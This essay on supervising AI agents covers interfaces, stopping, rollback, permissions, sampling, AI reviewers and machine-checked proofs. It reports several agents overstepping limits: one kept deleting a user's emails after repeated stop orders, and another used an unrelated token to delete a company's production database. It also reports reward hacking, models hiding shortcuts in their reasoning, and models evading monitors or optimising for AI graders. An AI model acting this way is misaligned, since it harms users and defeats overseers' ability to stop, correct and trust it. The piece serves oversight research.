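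Once the experiment is running, a chart shows the best score so far, which usually rises quickly and then levels off. An evolution tree shows which program came from which, so the mathematician can follow one line of ideas. They can also open a program to see a short AI summary of its strategy, the mathematical object it built (here, the positions of the balls) and a drawing of that object. Participants relied mostly on the chart, the objects and the drawings, and rarely on the code. They checked on the experiment several times on the first day, then about once a day or less.

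### When a better score means nothing

Participants couldn't assume that a rising score meant real progress, because it might come from a rounding error, a lucky arrangement or reward hacking by AlphaEvolve. One participant said that often, when an experiment seemed to be going well, "it was cheating". Another reported that AlphaEvolve had created a new kind of list and changed the meaning of "length". If an evaluation function rewards long lists, a program can then score well by returning a short list with a huge reported length. This works even though AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluation function. The critique agent caught many common loopholes before experiments began, but new ones still appeared during them.

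A score can also fail by giving too little guidance. One mathematician wanted to cut all the edges of a shape with as few hyperplanes (flat cuts through a space of any dimension) as possible. AlphaEvolve quickly found the easy solutions and then made no further progress. A member of the development team explained that the score was too sparse, because it didn't show whether a failed attempt was close to working. The mathematician suggested partial credit for cutting most of the edges, but warned that in this problem cutting 99% of them is very different from cutting 100%. The team member proposed a high penalty for each missed edge.

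Invented numbers show why the size of the penalty matters. Here the score is the number of hyperplanes plus the penalties, and lower is better:

| Attempt | Penalty of 0.1 per missed edge | Penalty of 2 per missed edge |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hyperplanes, no edges missed | 6 | 6 |
| 5 hyperplanes, 1 edge missed | 5.1 | 7 |
| 5 hyperplanes, 8 edges missed | 5.8 | 21 |

With the low penalty, both incomplete answers score better than the complete one. With the high penalty, the complete answer scores best, and AlphaEvolve still gets a better score for missing one edge than for missing eight.

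The mathematician's goal stayed the same throughout this exchange, and only the scoring changed. Intentmaking therefore includes learning how to express a goal as well as deciding on one. Bäuerle and colleagues similarly distinguish experimenting on the mathematics from experimenting on the AI system. With better models, users may need to do less work on the scoring, but a model can't determine a preference that the user hasn't formed yet. One participant, for example, let an experiment continue to see whether simpler solutions would appear.

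All this revising soon left participants with dozens of slightly different experiments, and one participant had to open each to remember how it differed. Another asked for a tree showing how each version had changed from the last. AlphaEvolve's evolution tree did this for programs within an experiment, but there was no similar tree for the experiments.

The study is better evidence of how these people worked than of how much the interface helped them. Bäuerle and colleagues had built the tool they were evaluating, they relied mainly on interviews and messages, and they had no comparison group working without it. Participants could also ask the developers for advice, as in the hyperplane exchange, and had no strict limit on computing costs. A group that paid for every experiment might not be able to afford 200 attempts.

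Mathematics of this kind also suits AlphaEvolve because a program can score the results. Lauritzen points out that a contract's wording is only really tested when a judge interprets it. A lawyer steering an agent may go through the same cycle of revising and interpreting, but without a chart showing whether the draft is improving.

### Messages and edited plans

The simplest way for a supervisor to steer an agent is to send it a message while it works. The software has to deliver the message between the agent's steps, because the model can't read it while a tool is running. GitHub Copilot can either add the message to the current work, which GitHub calls steering, or hold it until that work is finished, which GitHub calls queueing. GitHub describes steering as "best-effort". If the agent has already started a command that copies 9,000 subscriptions, the message takes effect after the command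 ends.

Users of Claude Code can press a key to deliver a message sooner. But according to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, any running command that can move to the background does so and keeps running. The agent might therefore read "stop copying" while the copying continues.

Even when a message arrives, the model may not act on it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI director at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account of what followed. The inbox was so large that the software compacted the conversation, replacing older messages with a summary, and the instruction to wait was lost. The agent began deleting emails. Yue wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept going. Yue had to run to the computer and, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs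 to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026), kill every process on it. A stop request is more dependable when the surrounding software enforces it than when a model has to interpret it.

Editing the plan lets a supervisor change several future steps at once, but only if the agents read the new version. In Claude Code, an ordinary subagent doesn't see the main conversation. Anthropic explains that the subagent starts from a task description written by the agent that launched it. If the supervisor later changes the plan, the subagent continues with the old task unless the lead agent passes on the correction.

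An agent can also change more than it was asked to. Lauritzen describes asking an agent to correct clause three of a contract, then having to check whether it had changed clause four. Legora's software lets a lawyer highlight a clause so that the agent changes only that part. Lauritzen also suggests that an agent with a question make a provisional decision, log it and continue, so that a person can reverse it later. This avoids waiting for an answer, but if the third of 40 decisions is wrong, the agent may have to redo much of the work that followed.

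### Forks

A fork copies a run at a chosen point so the copy can continue in a different direction. If two agents have spent an hour studying the shop's payment code, the programmer can fork the conversation, have one copy lock the order and the other attach unique numbers, and compare the results. Neither copy has to repeat the reading.

The software has to save the conversation and give each copy its own files. In Claude Code, a fork inherits the whole conversation, and its edits can go into a separate working copy of the project. Without separate files, the two repairs might overwrite each other. Separate files don't isolate actions outside the project, so if two forks each send a test email to customers, the customers will be sent both.

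A fork also inherits any mistake made before the split. If the agent misread a log in the first half-hour, both copies start with the same wrong idea, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Each fork also adds a branch for the supervisor to understand, as the mathematicians found with their experiments.

### Pausing and stopping

Pausing halts a run so that it can continue later, while stopping ends the run or abandons the current step. Both need a safe place to halt. When a Copilot user cancels an operation, GitHub lets any file write already under way finish, so that the file isn't left half-written, and abandons the remaining changes. This protects each file but can leave the project partly changed. For example, an agent repairing an online shop might have changed the checkout page but not the payment code.

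Stopping the agent on the screen may also leave others running. Claude Code starts most subagents in the background, allows up to 20 at once by default, and lets them start further subagents, up to three layers deep. In May 2026, one key interrupted the main agent and a separate shortcut stopped the background subagents, according to Anthropic. Other tools leave different things running:

- In OpenAI's Codex, *Preserve background terminals on interrupt and rename cleanup command to /stop* changed the interrupt key so that it no longer ended background commands. Users need another command for those.
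- OpenClaw doesn't automatically cancel child agents when the agent that started them finishes or runs out of time.
- In *Subagents and nested subagents disappear from chat pane but still running*, a user of the coding tool Cursor reported losing sight of subagents in runs of more than half an hour.

Some of this is reasonable. A programmer who interrupts an agent to correct it may not want to shut down the test server it was using. But someone who presses stop in an emergency probably wants everything to stop.

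A stopped agent can also start again. When a Claude Code user stops a subagent, its row stays on the screen for 30 seconds, and during that time the software blocks messages to it from the lead agent. After the row disappears, a message from the lead agent can restart the subagent, so the user also needs to tell the lead agent to drop the task.

Even a perfect stop affects only the agents, and won't recall an email they have already sent.

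### Checkpoints and rollback

A checkpoint is a saved state of a run, and a rollback returns the run to that state. Rolling back can work better than sending a correction because it removes earlier messages. In the AGDebugger experiment, such messages may have kept late edits from working.

However, rolling back to a checkpoint may preserve much less work than a user expects. According to Anthropic, Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each user prompt. If a programmer gives an agent one instruction and leaves it alone for two days, the only checkpoint may be the one at the beginning. Rolling back to it would discard all the agent's work, good and bad.

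The checkpoints also leave out many kinds of change:

| Change | Does rolling back restore it? |
|---|---|
| The main agent edits a file with its editing tools | Usually |
| An agent moves, deletes or rewrites a file with a shell command | No |
| A background subagent edits a file | No |
| Another session edits a file | Usually not |

Copilot's rollback skips files larger than 10 megabytes, and if more than 500 files change in one turn, it saves none of that turn's changes. It therefore can't be relied on to undo an especially large change by an agent. GitHub's instructions are also contradictory about whether restoring files removes the user's own later edits, which is worth finding out before an emergency.

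OpenAI's *Codex App Server* uses "rollback" to mean dropping recent turns from the agent's context, not restoring files. The agent may then repeat an edit that is still in the code. If a user restores the files but keeps the conversation, the agent may assume that a repair it made is still in the code. Restoring both the files and the conversation avoids this mismatch.

Both Anthropic and GitHub limit their rollback features to files. An action outside the project is reversible only if some other system can restore what was there before. A refund returns a customer's money, but it doesn't reverse an overdraft fee or give back the time they spent complaining. Restoring yesterday's copy of the customer database brings back deleted records but also erases today's orders.

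### Budgets and permissions

A supervisor can also set limits before a run that apply when nobody is watching. A budget limits how much time, money or computing an agent may use, or how many actions it may take. The software has to count everything, including subagents' work, and halt the run at the limit. Claude Code can limit the number of turns a subagent takes, and marks the result as partial if the subagent reaches that limit. But the lead agent can resume that subagent, and Claude Code doesn't limit the total number of subagents a session may start.

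A budget works well against runs that go in circles, but poorly against harmful actions that take little effort, such as deleting a database with one command. A budget may also stop a run at a bad moment, such as halfway through moving a set of customers, unless the agents finish each set before starting the next.

Restricted permissions limit what an agent can do, for example by letting it read the customer database but not change it. They must be enforced by software that the agent can't override. Yue's instruction not to act was only a request to the model. A read-only connection to the email account would have prevented the deletions even after the agent lost the instruction.

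Permissions fail when the agent has another way to do the same thing. In Anthropic's example, a subagent without file-editing tools can still change files through shell commands. To prevent this, a user can install a script that checks each command before it runs. Nielsen argues that users should also be able to lock parts of a task, for instance by letting an agent change its search method but not the evaluation function. AlphaEvolve already enforced that lock, but its programs still exploited flaws in the function, because locking it doesn't correct them.

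### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* is the founder's account, written about 30 hours later. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when a set of login details didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway.

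The agent needed a token (a password for programs) and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created it to manage web addresses and hadn't realised that it also allowed deletions. The agent sent one command to delete the volume that held the live database and its backups. Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation, and the whole thing took nine seconds.

On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup, then spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payments, calendars and emails. On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the missing data. According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Railway's chief executive had stepped in and restored it within 30 minutes. Railway had kept separate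 disaster backups.

For a supervisor to intervene in time, the following must be true:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm is permanent

At 250 words a minute, a person can read about 37 words in nine seconds. In Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment, problems that operators failed to notice waited an average of 264 seconds. The agent wouldn't have received a message until the command finished, and a budget would have prevented the action only if it allowed no actions at all. A checkpoint of local files wouldn't have included a database on Railway's servers.

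A permission prompt might have helped, but the command identified the volume only by a long code, and nothing in it showed that the volume held live customer data. Crane proposes a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as typing the volume's name or replying to a text message. A person who had to type the name would at least have known what they were about to delete.

A token with narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion without anyone having to react. Crane wrote that Railway offered no such tokens. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, wrote that it did offer them, but that the process for creating tokens hadn't made the choice obvious. Both had an interest in who was blamed. On either account, the person who created the token didn't know what it could do.

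Crane also presents the agent's written "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, and the command and its result are better evidence. The agent wrote the confession afterwards, in response to a question, and a model can produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its earlier decision.

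Railway already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its website, but deletions requested by programs took effect immediately. In *Postgres volume lost* (2026), a customer asked for help after losing a volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. After the later PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the window to deletions requested by programs, as its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) describes. This is a form of management by exception, since the deletion goes ahead unless someone cancels it, but people now have two days to intervene instead of nine seconds.

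Two days is enough only if someone notices the loss in that time. PocketOS noticed because its customers couldn't work. If an agent deleted an archive of invoices that the shop's accountant opens once every 90 days, the chance of the accountant opening it within those two days would be only about 2%.

Payments and emails usually can't have an undo window once sent, but an agent can often send them in stages. If the shop charged ten customers at midnight and waited until morning to charge the rest, the tax mistake would affect ten people instead of 9,000. A small trial like this works for faults that affect nearly everyone. If a fault affects one customer in 1,000, a random sample of ten has only about a 1% chance of including an affected customer.

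## Checking work that nobody reads in full

An undo window or a small trial helps only if somebody notices the fault. A programmer who can't read a run's whole trace can read a summary, check a random sample, ask an AI reviewer, run tests or, occasionally, get a mathematical proof. Each method reduces the reading by relying on something else, such as the model that wrote the summary or the person who chose the tests.

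### Summaries

The engineers in Anthropic's workforce study each had about 8.5 million tokens of agent output a week, and a person can read about 20,000 tokens in an hour. A summary of the week that takes an hour to read must therefore leave out more than 99.7% of the text. Most of that text isn't needed, but the model that writes the summary chooses which details to include, and it may leave out some that the reader would have recognised as important. In the shop's subscription move, for example, "the old prices include tax" looks like a minor remark about file formats to anyone who doesn't know that the new payment company adds tax itself.

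Agents lose details in the same way when the software compacts a long conversation, which is how Summer Yue's agent lost the instruction to wait. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which introduces a 2026 model, explains that each compaction can drop details like why a repair failed or how a component works. To address this, OpenAI lets the agent keep notes throughout the run and search the earlier text, so it can still find a test result missing from its notes. A supervisor can search a trace too, but first has to suspect that the summary left something out.

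Details can also disappear at each level of a team. Suppose a subagent, a lead agent and a final report each have a 90% chance of passing on the fact that the old prices include tax. The programmer has only a 73% chance of reading it (0.9³ ≈ 0.73).

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 mostly measured how well models find errors in traces. There is no established rate at which AI summaries of traces omit something important, and a summary with no false sentences could still leave out the one fact that would have made the programmer postpone the switch. Omissions would be harder to measure than false statements, which a researcher can find by comparing each sentence of the summary with the trace. To count omissions, somebody has to decide beforehand what the summary should contain, for example by planting ten important facts in a trace and counting how many reach the report.

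The programmer can reduce this risk by getting part of the report from ordinary software. A short program can list every changed file, every failed command and every job still running, without a model deciding which ones matter. The programmer can also ask the agent fixed questions, such as which approaches it abandoned and which tests failed before they passed. If the agent says no tests failed but the software lists six failures, the programmer can start reading at those failures.

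### Whether the trace is a faithful record

Even someone who read the whole trace might not learn why the agent acted as it did. Software records the commands and their results, but the model writes the reasoning and can leave out a shortcut it took.

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a penalty that was meant to discourage a model from taking shortcuts but was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The model could then avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing less about them.

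*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes measurements of a model's reward hacking during training from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in what the model wrote, while features of its solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

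To see what this means for a reader, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in a batch of work at the start, and that the 26% increase applies directly to their number:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Someone searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have thought the model was behaving much better, although it was taking more shortcuts and hiding four times as many. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible in this way, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

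This was a small run and Google did not use it in any production model, so the percentages don't apply to the agents that programmers use. The model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end of the run, so its reasoning remained worth reading. But a supervisor can't treat a lack of suspicious remarks as proof that the model did nothing suspicious. Google says it avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning, partly for this reason.

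A model might also hide something without such training if it can control what its reasoning contains. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, scored higher on a test of this ability than any current model, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because the test didn't yet exist. A LessWrong commentary also titled *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model can keep incriminating details out of its reasoning and evade internal monitors on sabotage tasks. Neither finding shows how often a model hides things in ordinary work.

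The recorded actions are stronger evidence than the agent's reasoning because any shortcut the agent takes in the code remains there. If a test compares the shop's charges with a fixed list, an agent might write code that returns the list instead of calculating the charges. Its reasoning may not mention this, but a programmer who knows which file to open can see it.

### Checking a random sample

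A random sample lets the programmer judge a large run from a small part of it, without relying on the agent to choose that part. Suppose a share *p* of the actions is faulty and the programmer recognises a fault whenever they look at one. A single random check misses the faults with probability 1 − *p*. Two checks both miss with probability (1 − *p*)², and in general:

chance that *n* checks all miss = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

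If 1% of the actions are faulty, 100 checks have a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, chance of missing them all. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the programmer needs the smallest *n* for which 0.99ⁿ is no more than 0.05, which is 299. The same calculation for other fault rates gives:

| Faulty actions | Chance that 100 checks miss all | Chance that 299 checks miss all | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
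|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 74% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 97% | 29,956 |

At two minutes each, 299 checks take ten hours, and 29,956 take about 25 working weeks. The formula assumes that the run is much larger than the sample. If a run has 10,000 actions and one is disastrous, 299 checks have a 3% chance of including it. The programmer would have to check 9,500 actions for a 95% chance.

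Sampling is a good way to estimate how common a fault is, but it can easily miss a single disastrous action. If *n* checks find nothing wrong, a reviewer can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 3/*n*. After 299 clean checks, that limit is 1%, so a run of 10,000 actions could still contain up to 100 faulty ones.

These figures also assume that the checker never misses a fault. At a 1% fault rate, a checker who recognises only 80% of the faults they look at needs 373 checks instead of 299. A checker who recognised only 13.6%, the rate at which the paid testers refused dangerous commands, would need about 2,200.

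Some faults come from how actions combine. Each of the four payment edits looked sensible alone, but together they caused the double charge. If those edits were among 1,000 and the programmer checked a random 100, there would be only about a 1% chance that the sample included both the order record and the retry code. Checking every edit in ten tasks might take as long as checking 100 scattered edits, but would be more likely to reveal this sort of fault.

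### Checking the riskiest actions more often

Risk-weighted sampling gives actions that could do more harm a higher chance of selection. Suppose 100 of a run's 10,000 actions move money, delete data or contact customers, and the programmer has time for 299 checks:

| | Total actions | Checked with simple sampling | Checked with risk weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 100 | About 3 | 100 |
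| Routine | 9,900 | About 296 | 199 |

A programmer who checks every action in the high-risk group is certain to look at the disastrous one if it is there, instead of having a 3% chance of doing so. High-risk groups may often be small enough to check in full, because so few of agents' actions are irreversible.

The method depends on sorting the actions correctly. If the disastrous action is put in the routine group, the chance of checking it falls from 3% to 2%. The programmer can't rely on an agent to rate its own actions, so it is safer to sort by facts that software can record, such as whether a command deletes anything and which server it affects. The programmer should still check some routine actions, partly to find out whether the sorting works.

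Risk weighting also makes the raw results misleading. Suppose the programmer finds four faults among the 100 high-risk actions and two among the 199 routine ones. Six faults in 299 checks is a rate of 2%. But each routine check represents about 50 actions, so the two routine faults represent about 100. The best estimate for the run is therefore about 104 faults, or 1%.

An audit after the run can't prevent harm done during it, so the programmer or an AI reviewer has to check actions like sending a payment before they happen.

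### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can read every action, so the supervisor does not need to choose a sample but has to trust the reviewer to notice faults. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) divides debugging agents into storing their traces, finding which step or component caused a failure, and using that diagnosis to make a fix. Finding the cause is especially hard when traces are long.

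In 2025, AI models were poor at finding errors in agents' traces. *TRAIL* (2025) tested them on 148 traces, with errors marked by people, from agents that repaired software or searched for information. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), which used the same traces to test a newer method, counts 841 errors in them, or between five and six per trace. It scores a reviewer separately on finding where an error is, naming its type, and doing both. A supervisor mostly needs the location, because a reviewer that points to the right step saves the supervisor the search even if it calls a planning mistake a reasoning mistake.

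Models have improved so much since then that the 11% figure doesn't indicate how well a reviewer would perform in late 2026. Anthropic has since examined the bugs behind past incidents on its website, claude.ai, and found that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of them before they went live, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

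These bugs had already got past whatever checks were in place when the code was written, so they were probably harder to notice than most, and catching a third of them would be a real gain. But the comparison doesn't show how many harmless changes the reviewer would have flagged. Serious bugs are rare, so most of its warnings could be false. Checking those warnings would add to the work of human code review, which The Decoder reports is already a bottleneck at Anthropic.

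Anthropic also tested whether models could improve on people's decisions. It selected 129 moments in real research sessions when a person had taken a poor route. Claude Mythos Preview suggested a better next step in 64% of them, compared with 51% for a model from six months earlier. Because every case involved a poor decision, the test doesn't show how often the model would have argued against a good one.

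### Judging work with no right answer

Reviewing is harder when no test can settle whether the reviewer is right. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The study kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, using only judgements in which the researchers had strong confidence, and asked models which proposal in each pair was better.

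The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree 77% of the time. Someone guessing on all 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so even the best model did only slightly better than guessing. Almost all the other models scored within that range.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with researchers.

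The test may underestimate what a reviewer could do. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and could not search the web. Another asked whether models would do better if they could debate, as the researchers had. Discussion does seem to matter, since the researchers' estimated agreement beforehand was only 53%, and some of their disagreements came from misreading a proposal.

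Baig and colleagues also found some evidence that, when two proposals answered the same question, the models paid too much attention to how directly each one answered it. On 74 pairs where the proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 69% of the time. A reviewer of the shop's code could make a similar mistake by approving a repair that closely matches the request, even though the request was a bad idea.

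An agent may also learn to produce work that AI reviewers will approve. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but it fits how AlphaEvolve exploited its scoring function. If an agent was trained to satisfy AI graders, approval from a similar AI reviewer is weaker evidence that its work is good.

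### When reviewers make the same mistakes

A second reviewer helps only with the faults that the first one misses. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same fault only 4% of the time. Otherwise, the chance depends on the correlation between their mistakes, *r*, which is 0 when the mistakes are unrelated and 1 when both reviewers always miss the same faults. With *m* as the share that each reviewer misses:

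chance that both miss = *m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

If each reviewer misses 20% of faults (*m* = 20%) and the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, both miss the same 12% of faults, three times as many as if their mistakes were unrelated. If the correlation is 1, both miss the same 20%, and the second reviewer catches nothing that the first missed.

Two reviewers based on the same model are especially likely to share blind spots. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) summarises an experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues on activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. The researchers built one oracle from a model with an artificial obsession with Italian food, and another from a model with an artificial obsession with military submarines. Each oracle caught the other model's obsession but was worse at detecting the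 one it had inherited. A further 20 models, each with a secret word, showed the same pattern.

Real agents' mistakes are less conspicuous than an obsession with submarines, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly ordinary reviewers' errors are correlated. Still, it suggests using a reviewer based on a different model from the one that did the work. This may not be enough, because different companies train their models on much of the same text. A common misconception about how payment systems handle retries, for example, could appear in all of them.

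Reviewers can also make the same mistake because they read the same misleading material. If two reviewers get only the agent's summary, neither can notice what the summary left out. The programmer could give one reviewer the original request and the finished code, and have the other try to make the shop charge a customer twice. The second reviewer might find the fault by triggering it, without recognising it in the code.

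Comparing the reviewers' findings can also give a rough estimate of how many faults remain. Suppose one finds 20 faults and the other 15, and 12 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 12 of the first reviewer's 20, or 60%. If its 15 faults are also 60% of all the faults, there are 25 in total. Together they found 23 different faults, so about two remain. But this works only if their mistakes are unrelated. If there are faults that neither can detect, the estimate will be too low. By planting a few known faults, the programmer could directly measure what share the reviewers catch, at least for that kind of fault.

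### What passing tests establish

A test runs a program on a particular input and compares the result with the expected one. Unlike a summary or a review, it shows what the program did, and anyone can run it again, so the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had some reason to rely on tests. But a passing test shows only that the program gives the expected result for that input.

Nobody can test every case. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion, possible inputs. At a billion tests a second, testing them all would take about 585 years. Programmers instead pick a few cases to represent the rest, which works if they know where the program might behave differently. Someone who never thinks about failed payments could write 500 tests for an online shop without testing what happens when a payment fails and the shop tries again.

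An agent that writes both the code and its tests can make the same mistake in both. If an agent working on an online shop wrongly gives each retry of a payment a new payment number, it may also write a test that checks for a new number. The test will pass, and the shop will charge customers twice. Who decides the expected results therefore matters more than how many tests there are. For payments, the programmer could write the expected results and store the tests where the agent can't edit them.

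The programmer can also check a test by breaking the code on purpose. If they remove the line that reuses the stored number and every test still passes, the tests don't check for the double charge. This takes a minute and doesn't require reading the rest of the code.

High scores on standard tests don't show that a model's work will be acceptable. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real work from Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

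### What a machine-checked proof establishes

A mathematical proof can cover every case at once, even when there are 18 billion billion cases, too many for anyone to test. People can make mistakes in long proofs, but a proof assistant such as Lean can check each step. The author writes the theorem and proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. The check is the same whether a person or an AI model wrote the proof, and no matter how many failed attempts came first.

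In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a problem about quantum computers that had been open since 2008. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that its AI system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found a complete proof on the third day of a run. The proof checker Lean accepted that proof, and also accepted the final version after the system had improved the result twice.

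Scott Aaronson, who co-posed the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, hadn't yet understood its proof when he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). His reasons for believing it are that the proof assistant Lean has checked it and that human experts have gone through it and understood it. Lean's check matters because experts can be wrong, and an attempted proof that Aaronson had written about in 2019 turned out to contain an error. He didn't need to read the AI's three-day trace, because its failed attempts don't affect whether the final proof is correct.

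Somebody does still have to check that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended. The conjecture is about polynomials whose inputs are bits (zeros and ones) and whose values stay between 0 and 1. PSI gives this example:

f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

A bit's influence is the squared change in the value when that bit flips, averaged over all inputs. Flipping x₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes the value by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1. The squared change is 0.04 for half the inputs and zero for the rest, so its influence is 0.02. The influence of x₂ is also 0.02, and that of x₃ is 0.01.

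The conjecture is that some bit always has an influence of at least a fixed power of *v*/*d*. The variance, *v*, measures how much the polynomial's value varies, and the degree, *d*, is the largest number of bits multiplied together in one term. The conjecture was hard to prove because the minimum influence must not depend on *n*, the total number of bits.

Suppose someone had written *n* instead of *d* in the formal version. The statement would then be easy to prove, because the influences of all the bits add up to at least *v*, so at least one must be *v*/*n* or more. In the example, they add up to 0.30 and *v* is 0.0725. Lean would accept the proof, and every step would be correct, but we would learn almost nothing from it about quantum computers, whose inputs can have enormous numbers of bits. Lean can't detect this mistake because it checks the proof only against the statement as written,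 which may not be the one the author intended.

According to Swayne (2026) in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, PSI wrote both its own theorem and the original conjecture in Lean, which made the result easier to check. A mathematician can compare the Lean version of the conjecture and its definitions with the published one, which is far less work than following the proof. They should also have Lean list the axioms the proof uses, in case the proof assumes something that needed proving.

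People can also misunderstand a correct theorem. After PSI's announcement, a computer scientist told 137,000 followers that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out only one kind of quantum advantage, which he and Ambainis had expected to be impossible. The theorem applies to yes-or-no questions about random inputs and doesn't affect the best-known quantum algorithm, which factors large numbers. Swayne adds that the theorem limits how often a computer has to read its input, not how long the whole calculation takes.

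Experts are starting to rely on machine checking before they read a proof. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that another AI proof is correct, noting that there is "supposedly" a Lean version. That proof settled a question Yuen had left open in 2016. Readers who are told that Lean accepted a proof have to trust whoever reported it, but anyone with the files can check by running Lean themselves.

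The shop could in principle use the same method for its payment code. The programmer might ask an agent to prove that "no order is ever charged twice". Code that never charges anyone would satisfy this, so the statement also has to require that every completed order is charged once. The proof would rest on assumptions about the payment company, such as that it ignores any request with a number it has already seen. If the company deletes each number after 24 hours, a retry two days later will charge the customer again, even though the proof has no errors.

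## Whether a person can control what they cannot follow

Tests and proofs let the programmer judge the agents' finished code without following how they wrote it. But judging a result is less than controlling the process that leads to it, and there is an old argument that nobody can control a process too large for them to follow:

1. To control a process, a person needs a suitable response to each disturbance, meaning anything that could push the result away from the goal.
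2. A large run can meet far more disturbances than a person has responses.
3. Some outcomes therefore escape the person's control.

The argument comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the psychiatrist Ashby (1956) formalized it as a game between a source of disturbances and a regulator, which is anything that acts to keep the outcome on target.

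### Eight problems and two buttons

Suppose an agent can run into eight different problems. The programmer knows which one has occurred and can press either "Continue" or "Stop". The letters stand for the state in which the shop ends up:

| Problem | Outcome after "Continue" | Outcome after "Stop" | Programmer's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | Continue | a |
| 2 | b | a | Stop | a |
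| 3 | c | d | Continue | c |
| 4 | d | c | Stop | c |
| 5 | e | f | Continue | e |
| 6 | f | e | Stop | e |
| 7 | g | h | Continue | g |
| 8 | h | g | Stop | g |

The programmer has reduced eight possible outcomes to four, the fewest possible. Each letter appears only once under each of the two buttons, so the programmer can reach the same outcome for at most two problems, and eight problems must lead to at least 8/2 = 4 outcomes. If only outcome *a* is acceptable, the programmer achieves it for two of the eight problems, and would need at least eight different responses to achieve it for all of them.

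Ashby calls this the law of requisite variety. Variety is the number of distinct states a system can be in or responses a controller can make. It is convenient to measure it in bits, where each additional bit doubles the number of possibilities:

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

Eight problems amount to 3 bits and two buttons to 1 bit, which leaves at least 2 bits, or four outcomes. In a run with 20 either-or decisions, a programmer who answers three yes-or-no questions leaves at least 17 bits, or 131,072 outcomes. No invention can get around this limit, because it follows from how letters can fit into a table.

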